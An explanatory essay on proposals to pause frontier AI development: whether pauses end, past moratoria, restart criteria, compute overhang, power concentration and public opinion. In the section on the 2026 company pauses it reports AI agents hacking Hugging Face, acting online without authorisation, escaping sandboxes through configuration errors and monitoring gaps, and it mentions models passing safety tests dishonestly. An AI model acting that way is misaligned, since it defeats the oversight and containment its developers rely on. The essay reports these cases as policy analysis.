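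Few of the main proposals require proof, though the point about proof is strong against any that do. The Sanders–Casar pause, for instance, ends when a regulator is working and has rules. David Manheim, who debated Barnett that year, answered that research could continue during a moratorium and that experts could allow particular kinds of AI as they learned to make them safe. He also argued that governments must build a stop button before they need one. Barnett accepted that a brief pause might do some good.

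Barnett's argument also suggests that a pause would end. He thinks a ban lasting many decades would probably need something like a world government, because any country that broke it could become enormously rich. Governments have tried for years to close tax havens, which offer much smaller rewards. If a long ban is that hard to maintain, an ordinary pause is more likely to collapse than to last forever. Barnett replies that both outcomes count against campaigning for an indefinite ban. That is reasonable, but a pause that collapsed after five years would not freeze anything permanently.

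Bostrom describes two ways a pause could drag on even if everyone in charge wanted superintelligence eventually. One is procrastination. People give immediate unpleasantness far more weight than the same unpleasantness later, so a swimmer who has decided to go in may stand at the edge of cold water for a long time. Suppose a government counts today's dangers in full but counts everything later, good or bad, at half its value. It rates the danger of launching at 10 and the later benefits at 15. Launching today is worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, while launching next year is worth (15 − 10) / 2 = +2.5. The government sincerely plans to launch next year, but when next year comes it makes the same calculation and postpones again.

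A pause could also be prolonged without any inconsistency, because the people in charge are seldom very old or very ill and so personally lose little by waiting. By the time they have reason to hurry, younger people have replaced them. Bostrom gives no figures for this, but some can be calculated from his timing formula. Suppose the people in charge always have a 0.3% chance of dying within the year, roughly that of someone in their mid-forties in a rich country. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, they would launch after about 30 years, compared with about 20 for a population with Carlsmith's average death rate of 0.75%. If safety work removes only 1% a year, they would wait about 104 years instead of 26. A succession of healthy leaders could therefore extend a delay from about a generation to about a century, but the delay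 would still end if the risk kept falling.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement by either route. He worries more about a single dominant country or company, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create something close to such a body.

### Other ways a pause could go wrong

The last of the fourteen dangers on Bostrom's list is that a pause never ends. The list covers campaigns for a pause as well as pauses themselves. Several of the dangers involve AI work moving elsewhere instead of stopping. Developers might go underground or move to less careful countries, or a national security exemption might shift AI into military programmes with less outside scrutiny. Countries that had signed an agreement might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and fight.

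Other dangers are political. Governments that paused too early and saw no benefit might refuse to pause later, when it would help. If governments ignored the warnings and no disaster followed, people might stop listening to anyone who worried about AI. A campaign for a pause could also intensify the race by showing governments how valuable the technology is. It could provoke companies into uniting against safety researchers, or drive some of its supporters to violence.

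Even a pause that everyone obeyed could do harm. It might cause a recession, slow safety work with paperwork, or leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced. Its enforcers might become too powerful, and chips and methods accumulated during the pause might make progress more explosive once it ended.

Bostrom grants that a failed campaign could still do good, for example by bringing more money to safety research. He attaches no probabilities to the dangers he lists, and some make others less likely. A pause that drove most of the work underground, for instance, would be unlikely to prevent superintelligence forever. The list is useful to anyone designing a pause, but it can't show that pausing is worse than going ahead, because going ahead has dangers too.

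### What happened to earlier moratoria

Past moratoria give some idea of how often temporary halts last. The table covers five that people often mention in this debate.

| What stopped | When it began | What was supposed to end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments that put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses, into bacteria | July 1974 | A better understanding of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 to resume most of the work under safety rules |
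| New US funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | October 2014 | A new government policy on such research | Officials adopted a review procedure and lifted the pause in December 2017 |
| EU approval of new genetically modified crops | October 1998 | Rules on labelling and tracing | The rules took effect in April 2004 and some import approvals followed, but farmers still grow only one modified crop commercially |
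| Seven of Germany's oldest nuclear reactors | March 2011 | The end of three months and a safety review | Parliament voted in June 2011 to close every reactor, and the last ones shut in April 2023 |
| Attempts to produce a child by cloning | 1997 onwards | In most laws, nothing | Bans remain in dozens of countries |

Research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, is the best example for people who expect a pause to end. The biologist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked other scientists to hold off on certain experiments. About seven months later, scientists at the Asilomar conference matched precautions to the estimated danger of each kind of work. They hadn't proved that the experiments were safe, and they continued to defer the most dangerous ones. American officials turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and loosened them later as scientists gained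 experience. By 1982 doctors could prescribe human insulin made by modified bacteria.

The pause on virus research also ended, but only after more than three years, during which the government exempted some of the affected projects. The pause returned in May 2025, when President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy.

Germany is Barnett's main example of a temporary halt that became permanent. It supports his argument well in one respect, since the government closed the country's reactors even though the official safety review had found them better protected than Fukushima's against flooding and power failure. But a 2002 law already required Germany to give up nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident. The moratorium returned the country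 to a policy that many voters had supported for years.

The European crop halt officially ended, but many governments kept opposing the crops even after they got the rules they had asked for. In 2015 the EU let individual countries ban cultivation. Seventeen did so for their whole territory and two more for part of it. A pause on AI could end the same way if regulators started accepting applications but approved hardly any.

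Bans on human cloning are weaker evidence of inertia than they look, because cloning is still dangerous. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. They had implanted 79 embryos made from fetal cells to get two surviving babies. Lawmakers have also changed some of the rules. Australia banned all human cloning in 2002 and required a review. After the review, it allowed scientists to clone embryos for research but kept the ban on cloned children.

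The halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958, which Barnett also lists as one that became a permanent ban, collapsed in September 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States followed within weeks, and the treaty against tests in the atmosphere came only in 1963. A pause between rivals can therefore end even if no one has solved the problem it was meant to address.

The DNA and virus pauses, which ended most clearly, covered narrow sets of experiments. The specialists who had to stop wanted to resume, and officials listened to them. Someone was assigned early on to write new rules, which required precautions rather than proof of safety. With reactors, crops and cloning, many opponents objected to the technology itself, and no test result would have satisfied them. A pause on frontier AI would fall between these two groups. Companies would press much harder to resume than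 the biologists of 1974 did, but a passed safety test wouldn't change the minds of people who fear for their jobs.

These five cases can't establish how often pauses end. Even in a random sample, two clear endings out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. This sample isn't random, because people remember these cases for the controversy they caused.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, has collected a much longer list of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. In the early 1990s the American defence agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop machines that think, and spent the money on more practical computing.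 These cases suggest that countries can hold back a technology for a long time without a world government. That supports campaigners who say restraint is possible, but also Barnett's claim that a ban could last.

Maas warns that such cases are hard to count because historians write about the weapons that states built, while proposals dropped early leave few records. People may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, when politicians cancelled it for other reasons. He therefore thinks restraint is probably more common than it looks. It is also hard to estimate how long pauses last, because historians seldom write about a laboratory that stops for a fortnight and then resumes.

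Maas doesn't claim that restraint on AI would be wise or easy. Abandoned technologies often needed many years of work before anyone could sell a product, or depended on a single institution that could cancel them. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from each new model, so they would have the means and the motive to get a pause lifted.

### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their own work several times in 2026, and most of these pauses ended within weeks. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that this pause lasted two weeks and that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

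Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning that summer after its agents took unauthorised action on the internet, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a pause of several weeks that covered only higher-risk training environments. Mills and Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its guardrails.

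OpenAI's next pause, in September, was broader. The company stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

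OpenAI decided for itself that these repairs were enough. Three weeks after the restart, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in its internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified those fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

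Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing in October that it had also delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month while it improved protection against theft of its weights. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The postponement that Amodei described on 30 November is ongoing. If its six-week minimum runs from that date, it will last until at least 11 January 2027.

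Past pauses ended quickly because the companies could fix a specific problem and had strong reasons to start again. These pauses are poor evidence about whether a legal ban would end, since the companies couldn't lift one themselves. With voluntary pauses, the greater danger is that a company restarts too soon.

Bostrom prefers a pause by a leading developer because it would end when a competitor caught up. He expects a government moratorium to last longer, especially if it results from a mass movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful rather than from a technical judgement by officials. He thinks a tightly enforced international ban would be the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere.

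### Who would give permission to restart

Carlsmith says a government has to do two jobs during a pause, stopping dangerous work, which he calls red-lighting, and approving the next step, which he calls green-lighting. To stop a large training run, inspectors mainly need to find the chips and see how people are using them. To approve one, somebody has to understand the new system, judge the developer's evidence that it is safe, and have the authority to let it proceed. A government could become very good at red-lighting without ever setting up green-lighting, and its pause would then continue even if nobody had chosen a permanent ban.

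Within one country, a regulator can read a company's secret methods and keep them from its competitors. Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between rival countries. If the United States asked an international body to approve a new model, American officials would expect Chinese staff to pass the methods home, and China would fear the same from American staff. Leaked methods could also speed up secret projects and shorten the time the pause was effective. The countries could share everything, but the leader would lose its advantage. More neutral evaluators or AI-assisted checks might help, though nobody has shown that rival governments would trust them. Carlsmith concedes that if the danger were extreme enough, a regime that could only stop work might still be worthwhile.

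The proposals differ in what they would accept as a reason to restart.

The Statement on Superintelligence requires both scientific consensus and public support before a pause ends. Europe's experience with modified crops suggests that scientific agreement may not win public support. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of research by more than 500 groups, which had found that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. Five years later, many governments forbade cultivation anyway. Scientists also disagree far more about AI than they did about crops. The Statement's conditions would be easier to meet if it specified a panel, the majority required and a way to measure public support, but it does not.

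*Formal proof.* Engineers can prove that some software meets its specification. In 2009 researchers in Australia did this for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. The work took roughly twenty person-years. AI that writes mathematical proofs could greatly reduce that work, but it wouldn't remove the main obstacle, which is that nobody knows how to specify "will not harm people" for a neural network with billions of weights. Requiring proof that a frontier model is safe would therefore amount to an indefinite ban, as Barnett says. Proof is more promising for the software that confines a model. During its September tests, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a common compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code, according to The Straits Times. Mathematical checks can rule out many such flaws.

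Carlsmith favours tests at each new level of capability, the option closest to what the biologists did at Asilomar. He would let the standard for the next step change if unapproved projects were catching up, because holding back a careful developer does less good when a careless one is about to reach the same point. However, a model that recognises a test can pass it dishonestly, and Bostrom doubts that officials could specify sensible criteria precisely enough. He adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers base their decisions on the results. The German government did not base its decisions on the results of its reactor review.

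A fixed expiry date means that a pause ends unless its supporters act to extend it. Carlsmith suggests such sunset clauses as a protection against entrenched power. They sometimes work, as when the American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. But Congress repeatedly renewed surveillance powers from the Patriot Act originally due to expire in 2005, and Germany's three-month halt shows that a government can replace a temporary measure before it runs out. The date also doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, so a pause could end just after researchers had discovered a serious problem.

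A pause would be most likely to end at a sensible time if it combined an expiry date with tests that developers could pass. The agency could approve a model early if it passed the tests, and legislators would have to vote again to keep the restrictions after the expiry date. A determined majority could still extend the pause forever, but the pause wouldn't continue just because nobody was responsible for ending it. Amodei's waits of 60 to 90 days come close to this design, although his proposed agency could extend them without a new vote.

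### What happens when it ends

Even people who have agreed to lift a pause might hesitate because of overhang, since a company could use all the chips and methods that had built up during the pause to train a far more capable model at once. How much more capable would depend heavily on how long the pause had lasted. The table shows how much more training, measured by the performance it could produce, the same money would buy afterwards. The figures are based on chips doubling in performance per dollar every two and a half years, the rate Belrose used. In one column, methods improve at their recent rate, which halves the computing power needed every eight months, and in the other they improve half as fast.

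| Length of pause | Methods improve at their recent speed | Methods improve at half that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 years | 14 times | 4.9 times |
| 5 years | 720 times | 54 times |
| 10 years | 520,000 times | 2,900 times |

OpenAI used about 65 times as much computation for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have built up very little potential growth in computation compared with that step, and a two-year pause would build up less than one such step. A ten-year pause might build up two or three, and companies could try to take them all at once. The world would then have no chance to get used to the models in between, which is one of Bostrom's concerns. In his most extreme case, a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on ordinary consumer hardware, and by then no government could control it.

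The slower column is probably more accurate for a strict pause, because researchers need large numbers of chips to test new methods. Chip makers would also have less reason to expand if their biggest customers couldn't train new models. But existing AI could keep helping researchers find better methods, and companies might save money during the pause for one enormous training run. Nobody has observed a long pause in AI, and the company pauses of 2026 were far too short for an overhang to build up.

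An unused ability to train larger models doesn't always lead to a sudden jump. In early 2023 the final training run for a leading language model cost about $40 million. The biggest technology companies, each worth around a trillion dollars, could have afforded much larger runs straight away. They increased their spending in stages over several years, partly because they had to build data centres and didn't know whether bigger models would be profitable. After a pause they might move faster, especially if the data centres were already built and each company expected its rivals to rush.

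Overhang also mostly returns AI to the level it would have reached without the pause. The extra danger comes from getting there quickly, with less time to study each model along the way. Governments could reduce that danger by lifting the limit in stages. If they let the permitted amount of training computation triple every six months, companies would need a little over a year to work through a fourteenfold backlog of computing power. Regulators would also have to test what each new model could do, because measuring computation alone would miss improvements in methods.

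Whether a pause would end also depends on its design. Sanders's data centre moratorium would limit the build-up of computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares's ban on research into more efficient methods would limit the build-up of ideas, though it would mean a much broader halt. A rule that restricted only the largest training runs would let both computing power and ideas keep building up. If such a pause lasted for years, Barnett's worry would become hard to answer, because each extension would make the next one look more necessary.

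## Who would gain power and who would have a say

Each extension of a pause would also leave the same people in charge of AI for longer. The last claim in the freeze charge is that a pause protects whoever is ahead when it starts, which could be the leading companies, the governments that enforce it, or the country with the best AI.

### The leading companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets its regulator to serve it instead of the public. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said in August 2026 that a body that tested models before release would be a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices known for their queues, and that China would win while American models waited to be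 tested.

Anthropic's share offering, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, gave critics another argument. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, claims that Anthropic uses frightening warnings to win rules that hurt its competitors. He thinks it mainly wants to hold back open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the proposed evaluators aren't independent. It says METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

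Some people distrust Amodei without opposing regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and thinks an unregulated race for customers and investors is likely to end very badly. But Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei wrote, so Karpf doesn't want him or his industry to decide how fast AI advances.

Amodei answers that he doesn't want that power either. In an interview clip that the journalist Rupar (2026) posted in September, he says that it has always been "very strange" for a private company to build this technology, and that the government and the public need a stake in it. An honest executive would say this, but so would one who expected to get on well with the regulator, and in either case his motives matter less than what the rules would do.

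Suppose one company is four months ahead of its closest rival and waits three months before using a much stronger model to build the next one. If the rival doesn't wait, the lead shrinks to one month. If the law makes both wait, the rival loses the same three months when it builds a model that strong, and the lead returns to four months. Under a universal rule, the leader therefore loses time and revenue but keeps its lead. This helps explain why Amodei wants a law that covers companies unwilling to cooperate, and why his critics call the result a cartel.

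The rules could burden smaller companies more. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend half. Applying the rules only above a high threshold would solve much of this problem, because a start-up that can't afford a frontier training run would never reach it. This wouldn't help open-weight developers at the frontier. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a cautious regulator would have good reason to be stricter with these developers, and closed companies would benefit whether or not they had asked for this.

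The complaint about evaluators is easier to address. An evaluator who earns $200 million a year from one client has a reason to keep that client happy, as credit rating agencies did before the financial crisis of 2008. A government could choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all the companies. If Anthropic resisted such a change, its critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

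The accusation of self-interest fits pacing best and an indefinite ban worst. Investors value the leading companies largely for what they expect future models to earn, and Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid those models. The companies could still sell their existing models without fear of a newcomer building something better, but few shareholders would choose that trade. Sacks and Andreessen have interests too, since both invest in technology companies that stricter rules might slow down. Each side's interests are a reason to check its arguments carefully, but they can't show which side is right.

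### What governments would need to enforce a pause

To enforce a pause, governments could first require chip makers to report each sale. Inspectors could then visit the data centres that bought the chips. Carlsmith mentions Aguirre's proposals for technical aids, such as chips that report their location, connect only to approved partners or measure how much work they do.

Countries that refused to take part might lose access to new chips or face other sanctions. Carlsmith thinks governments may also need to threaten cyberattacks or military strikes against any member that expels the inspectors and starts building. He also suggests that countries could put approved data centres in places where others could easily destroy them if the agreement collapsed. That might deter cheating, but it would also give every member a target to attack in a crisis.

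The amount of inspection needed depends heavily on the size of the smallest cluster that matters. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts and is very hard to hide. Sixteen of those chips, the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, use about 20 kilowatts, as much as seventeen average American homes. Inspectors could watch the large sites much as the International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear plants, which few people consider a step towards tyranny. To find every small one, they would need access to ordinary offices and university basements. Too little inspection is also dangerous. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons but had no effective means of checking compliance.

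Critics fear that governments would keep this apparatus and use it for other purposes. Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarian rule among the dangers. He also thinks a military exemption might make it easier for officials to seize power, because only they would have advanced AI. A worldwide agreement that covered military projects could avoid this danger, but its enforcers would have authority everywhere.

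Barnett's claim that a long ban would need something like a world government started an argument in 2023 about how likely that outcome was. One reader replied that global totalitarianism was "extremely unlikely" whatever happened to AI, and that a campaign for a pause would make it only slightly more likely. He found it hard to imagine Western countries accepting the surveillance required, and he expected people to give up the pause rather than live under totalitarian rule.

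Barnett answered that totalitarian government is not unusual. Germany, the Soviet Union and China all had it in the last century, and about 26% of people now live in closed autocracies, where those who govern don't face competitive elections. Governments have also grown for two centuries, and people have formed larger and larger political units, from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. He thinks economic growth may have driven this trend, and that AI could accelerate it.

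Barnett is right that the risk isn't negligible, but his evidence concerns single countries, and no state has ever ruled the whole world. The reader's point about public resistance is reasonable for democracies but weaker for the quarter of humanity whose governments wouldn't need their consent. The two were also partly answering different questions. Barnett asked what a successful indefinite ban would require, while the reader asked how much a campaign would change the odds. If a campaign made a lasting worldwide ban five percentage points more likely, and one such ban in ten ended in global dictatorship, the campaign would add half a percentage point to the risk of dictatorship. That would be a serious harm, but it might be worth accepting if the campaign lowered the risk of extinction by several points. Barnett said he was much less sure about a brief pause, which would need far less enforcement.

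### The United States and China

No worldwide pause could work without the United States and China, and in September 2026 both reacted badly to Amodei's call for pacing. According to Business Today, Donald Trump said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". The Chinese government called the proposals fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. A foreign ministry spokesman said confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

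Beijing had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and his plan includes strict limits on chip exports, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out. In 2024 he had proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead by keeping chips from its adversaries, then use its military strength and a share of AI's benefits to persuade other countries to accept its leadership.

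Amodei's fear of an authoritarian lead is reasonable, since a government that already jails its critics could use powerful AI to do so more thoroughly. Carlsmith shares this fear, and complains that people who worry about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that restraint might help authoritarian states. But Amodei's plan would require China both to let foreigners verify what it was doing and to accept staying behind, which are hard to combine. As the earlier example of two racing countries shows, a country will agree to slow down only if it can tolerate the world that follows. Permanent second place makes that world look worse to China, so its version of the freeze charge is that the plan would freeze its rank.

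The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. In late September they announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, which used different terms. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using "superintelligence" to mean AI of any kind, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The Chinese State Council wrote "AI" throughout.

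On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures, as Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports.

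Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's official news agency reported that Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

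By the start of December 2026, the two countries had agreed to talk, to warn each other of incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions, but neither had agreed to slow down AI training. An incident channel and shared tests would be useful first steps towards a slowdown, because each country would have to know what the other was building before it could trust a promise to stop. But two countries that intended to race could want them just as much. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline while they went on building missiles.

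Other countries have even less say. The November export rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. The rule is separate from any pause, but a pause would also be enforced through export controls, and the exemption shows how easily the enforcing country can favour its own firms. Xi has appealed to countries in this position, saying in July that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". He has also proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies. A worldwide limit on training would suit countries with little say better if they helped to write it and got cheap access to existing models in return.

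### Would going ahead concentrate power more?

Advocates of restraint can reply that an unrestrained race may concentrate power more than a pause would. The first company or government to automate AI research might pull far ahead and entrench its rule. Carlsmith therefore thinks even a government that doesn't expect AI to escape human control could want an agreement, to stop a rival from suddenly gaining military supremacy. Extra time could also help societies decide how to keep courts, elections and rival institutions effective when machines do most of the work.

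Carlsmith says his main worry about restraint is that it can concentrate power too. He worries less about regulation within one country, because the regulator doesn't have to own the technology. The American aviation authority certifies aircraft without building any, and airlines can still choose between manufacturers. He worries more about plans that merge all frontier work into one project, or that rely on a single country with overwhelming military power to make everyone else comply. No neutral regulator exists between states, so whoever gave permission to proceed might also control the strongest AI. He suggests spreading oversight among several independent bodies and making them publish what they do.

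He doesn't try to work out whether restraint raises or lowers the risk overall, and the answer probably depends on the plan. A national regulator that made several companies wait would probably spread power better than a race would, because the companies would remain rivals and none could rush ahead unchecked. A single worldwide project might be worse than a close race among three or four developers. A worldwide ban with no project is harder to judge. Its inspectors would have great authority, but if they obeyed the ban themselves, they would have no superintelligence to help them keep it.

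### Who would pay for the delay

Some people would lose more from a pause than others. Bostrom points out that old and ill people have less time to wait, and that people with hard lives have more to gain if AI makes life better. Both groups should therefore usually want an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. The table applies his timing formula to particular people instead of the average person, assuming that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

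| Years a person has left without superintelligence | Highest risk of extinction at which an immediate launch is best | Best delay if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | None |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

The differences are probably larger than this, because the formula's constant death rate greatly overstates a healthy twenty-year-old's risk of dying. Someone that age could wait much longer than the table shows.

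Poverty makes little difference in this calculation if everyone would gain 1,400 years, because the extra time outweighs everything else, but it matters a lot if the gain is modest. In Bostrom's case of 20 extra years, the highest risk worth taking rises from one in three to two in three if life would also be twice as good. A poor farmer whose life would improve a lot might therefore rationally accept a risk that a contented professor would refuse.

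Bostrom then argues that policy should give extra weight to people who are badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Prioritarians would rather give a year of healthy life to a person who has had little good fortune than to one who has had plenty. Since the old, ill and poor gain most from getting advanced AI sooner, giving them extra weight shortens the best delay. The poor also tend to have fewer years left. Populations in poor countries are younger, but Bostrom notes that this doesn't make up for their shorter lives.

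One objection is that old people aren't badly off in this sense, because they have already had more life than the young. Bostrom imagines a child of ten and an adult of twenty who will both die at thirty unless they get a medicine that would let them live to fifty, but there is only one dose. He doubts that the child has the better claim just for having lived fewer years so far, and prefers to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, people of about eighty are worst off by that measure, since the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very old have already lived longer than most people ever will.

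The strongest argument on behalf of the young is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that a life is more or less complete after about seventy years. If so, an early launch risks depriving the young of a full life that the old have already had, while the old gain little if it works. The best delay is then significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view because people may undervalue late years only because those years now tend to bring illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

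That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would gamble on AI. Patients who won't trade even two months of life for excellent health seem rather cautious, and a failed launch would kill them. If policy gives old people extra weight, it also gives extra weight to what they want for their grandchildren, and Bostrom accepts that this would lengthen the best delay slightly.

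Bostrom's argument about poverty assumes that the poor would get the new medicine. Effective combination treatment for HIV arrived in 1996, but at the end of 2003 it reached only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, roughly 2% of those who needed it. Superintelligence might make treatment very cheap, or its owners might charge whatever they liked. If poor people would share the danger immediately but get the benefits only years later, they have less reason to hurry than his model implies.

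These comparisons leave out people who don't exist yet. Giving extra weight to the worst-off doesn't help them, because it is hard to say how badly off someone is if they are never born. They can't vote or answer a survey, so they depend entirely on living people to care about them. A policy that gave great weight to the dying and none to the unborn would almost automatically favour faster AI development.

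### What people say they want

Surveys can at least show what some living people think. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned one from the polling company YouGov in January 2025. Gallup ran another that spring with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China. The Future of Life Institute ran a third shortly before it published its Statement on Superintelligence. The table summarizes what each survey asked.

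| Survey | Sample | Choice put to people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Ban the development of AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| The same survey | The same adults | Require developers to prove that systems are safe before release | 87% in favour |
| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
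| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, only 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development. Two of the three survey sponsors wanted a ban, so their results deserve some skepticism. But Gallup's partner had no such aim, and its survey still found that people preferred rules to speed by about nine to one. Loaded questions are therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the support for caution.

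The surveys are much less clear about what kind of caution people want. In the British survey, at least 27% of people must have supported requiring proof of safety but not a ban, although Barnett would say the two are the same in practice. The American figure of 64% combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would welcome it after a convincing test. Gallup also found that 79% of Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries. If 80% chose rules over speed and 79% wanted a lead, at least 59% must have said both, so supporters and opponents of a slowdown could each quote the same survey accurately.

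Support also shifts with small changes in wording. In April 2023, after the first open letter, YouGov found that 58 to 61% of Americans supported a six-month pause, depending on how the question was worded. The research group Rethink Priorities used more neutral wording that month and found 51% in support and 25% opposed. None of these questions required people to weigh the risk of disaster against the patients who might die during the delay, which is the choice that Bostrom and his critics argue about. People might still choose to wait, but their answers to questions about rules don't show whether they would.

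Attitudes also differ widely between countries. In a Pew Research Center survey of more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, published in October 2025, half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but only 16% of South Koreans were. Across the countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI well, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The United States and China would have to lead any worldwide pause, but people elsewhere trust both less than the European Union.

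Pew also found that younger adults tend to be more excited about AI than older ones. Bostrom's account of their interests would suggest roughly the opposite. He warns that interests and stated preferences can differ, since people may disagree about the danger or care about their families. Older people may also not expect AI to extend their lives. But if older people don't want the gamble, it is hard to justify an early launch as being for their sake.

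All these surveys came before the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

### What a majority could decide

A steady majority for slowing AI would give an elected government good grounds to pass a law, as on any other subject. It would also undermine any claim that companies are racing because the public wants them to. But it would not show that the danger is real, since most people cannot estimate the risk any better than the experts who disagree about it.

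Majority support also falls well short of the consent a patient gives before surgery. The minority has not agreed, and it may include people who will die if a treatment comes late. Democracies routinely act without everyone's consent, as when they tax people who voted against the tax or delay a drug for more tests. But a government that relied on a majority to justify a pause would still owe something to the people harmed most by it, such as faster trials and early access to any medicines existing AI could help find.

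The same objection applies more strongly to going ahead. Suppose 60% of voters wanted superintelligence despite a 10% risk of extinction. The other 40% would face that risk too, and if extinction followed, they could not campaign to reverse the decision, as the losers of a vote on a pause could. Nobody has held such a vote. The companies are going ahead on the authority of their boards and investors, under laws that legislators mostly wrote before such systems existed. This gives them a kind of permission, but it doesn't show that the public has agreed to the risk.

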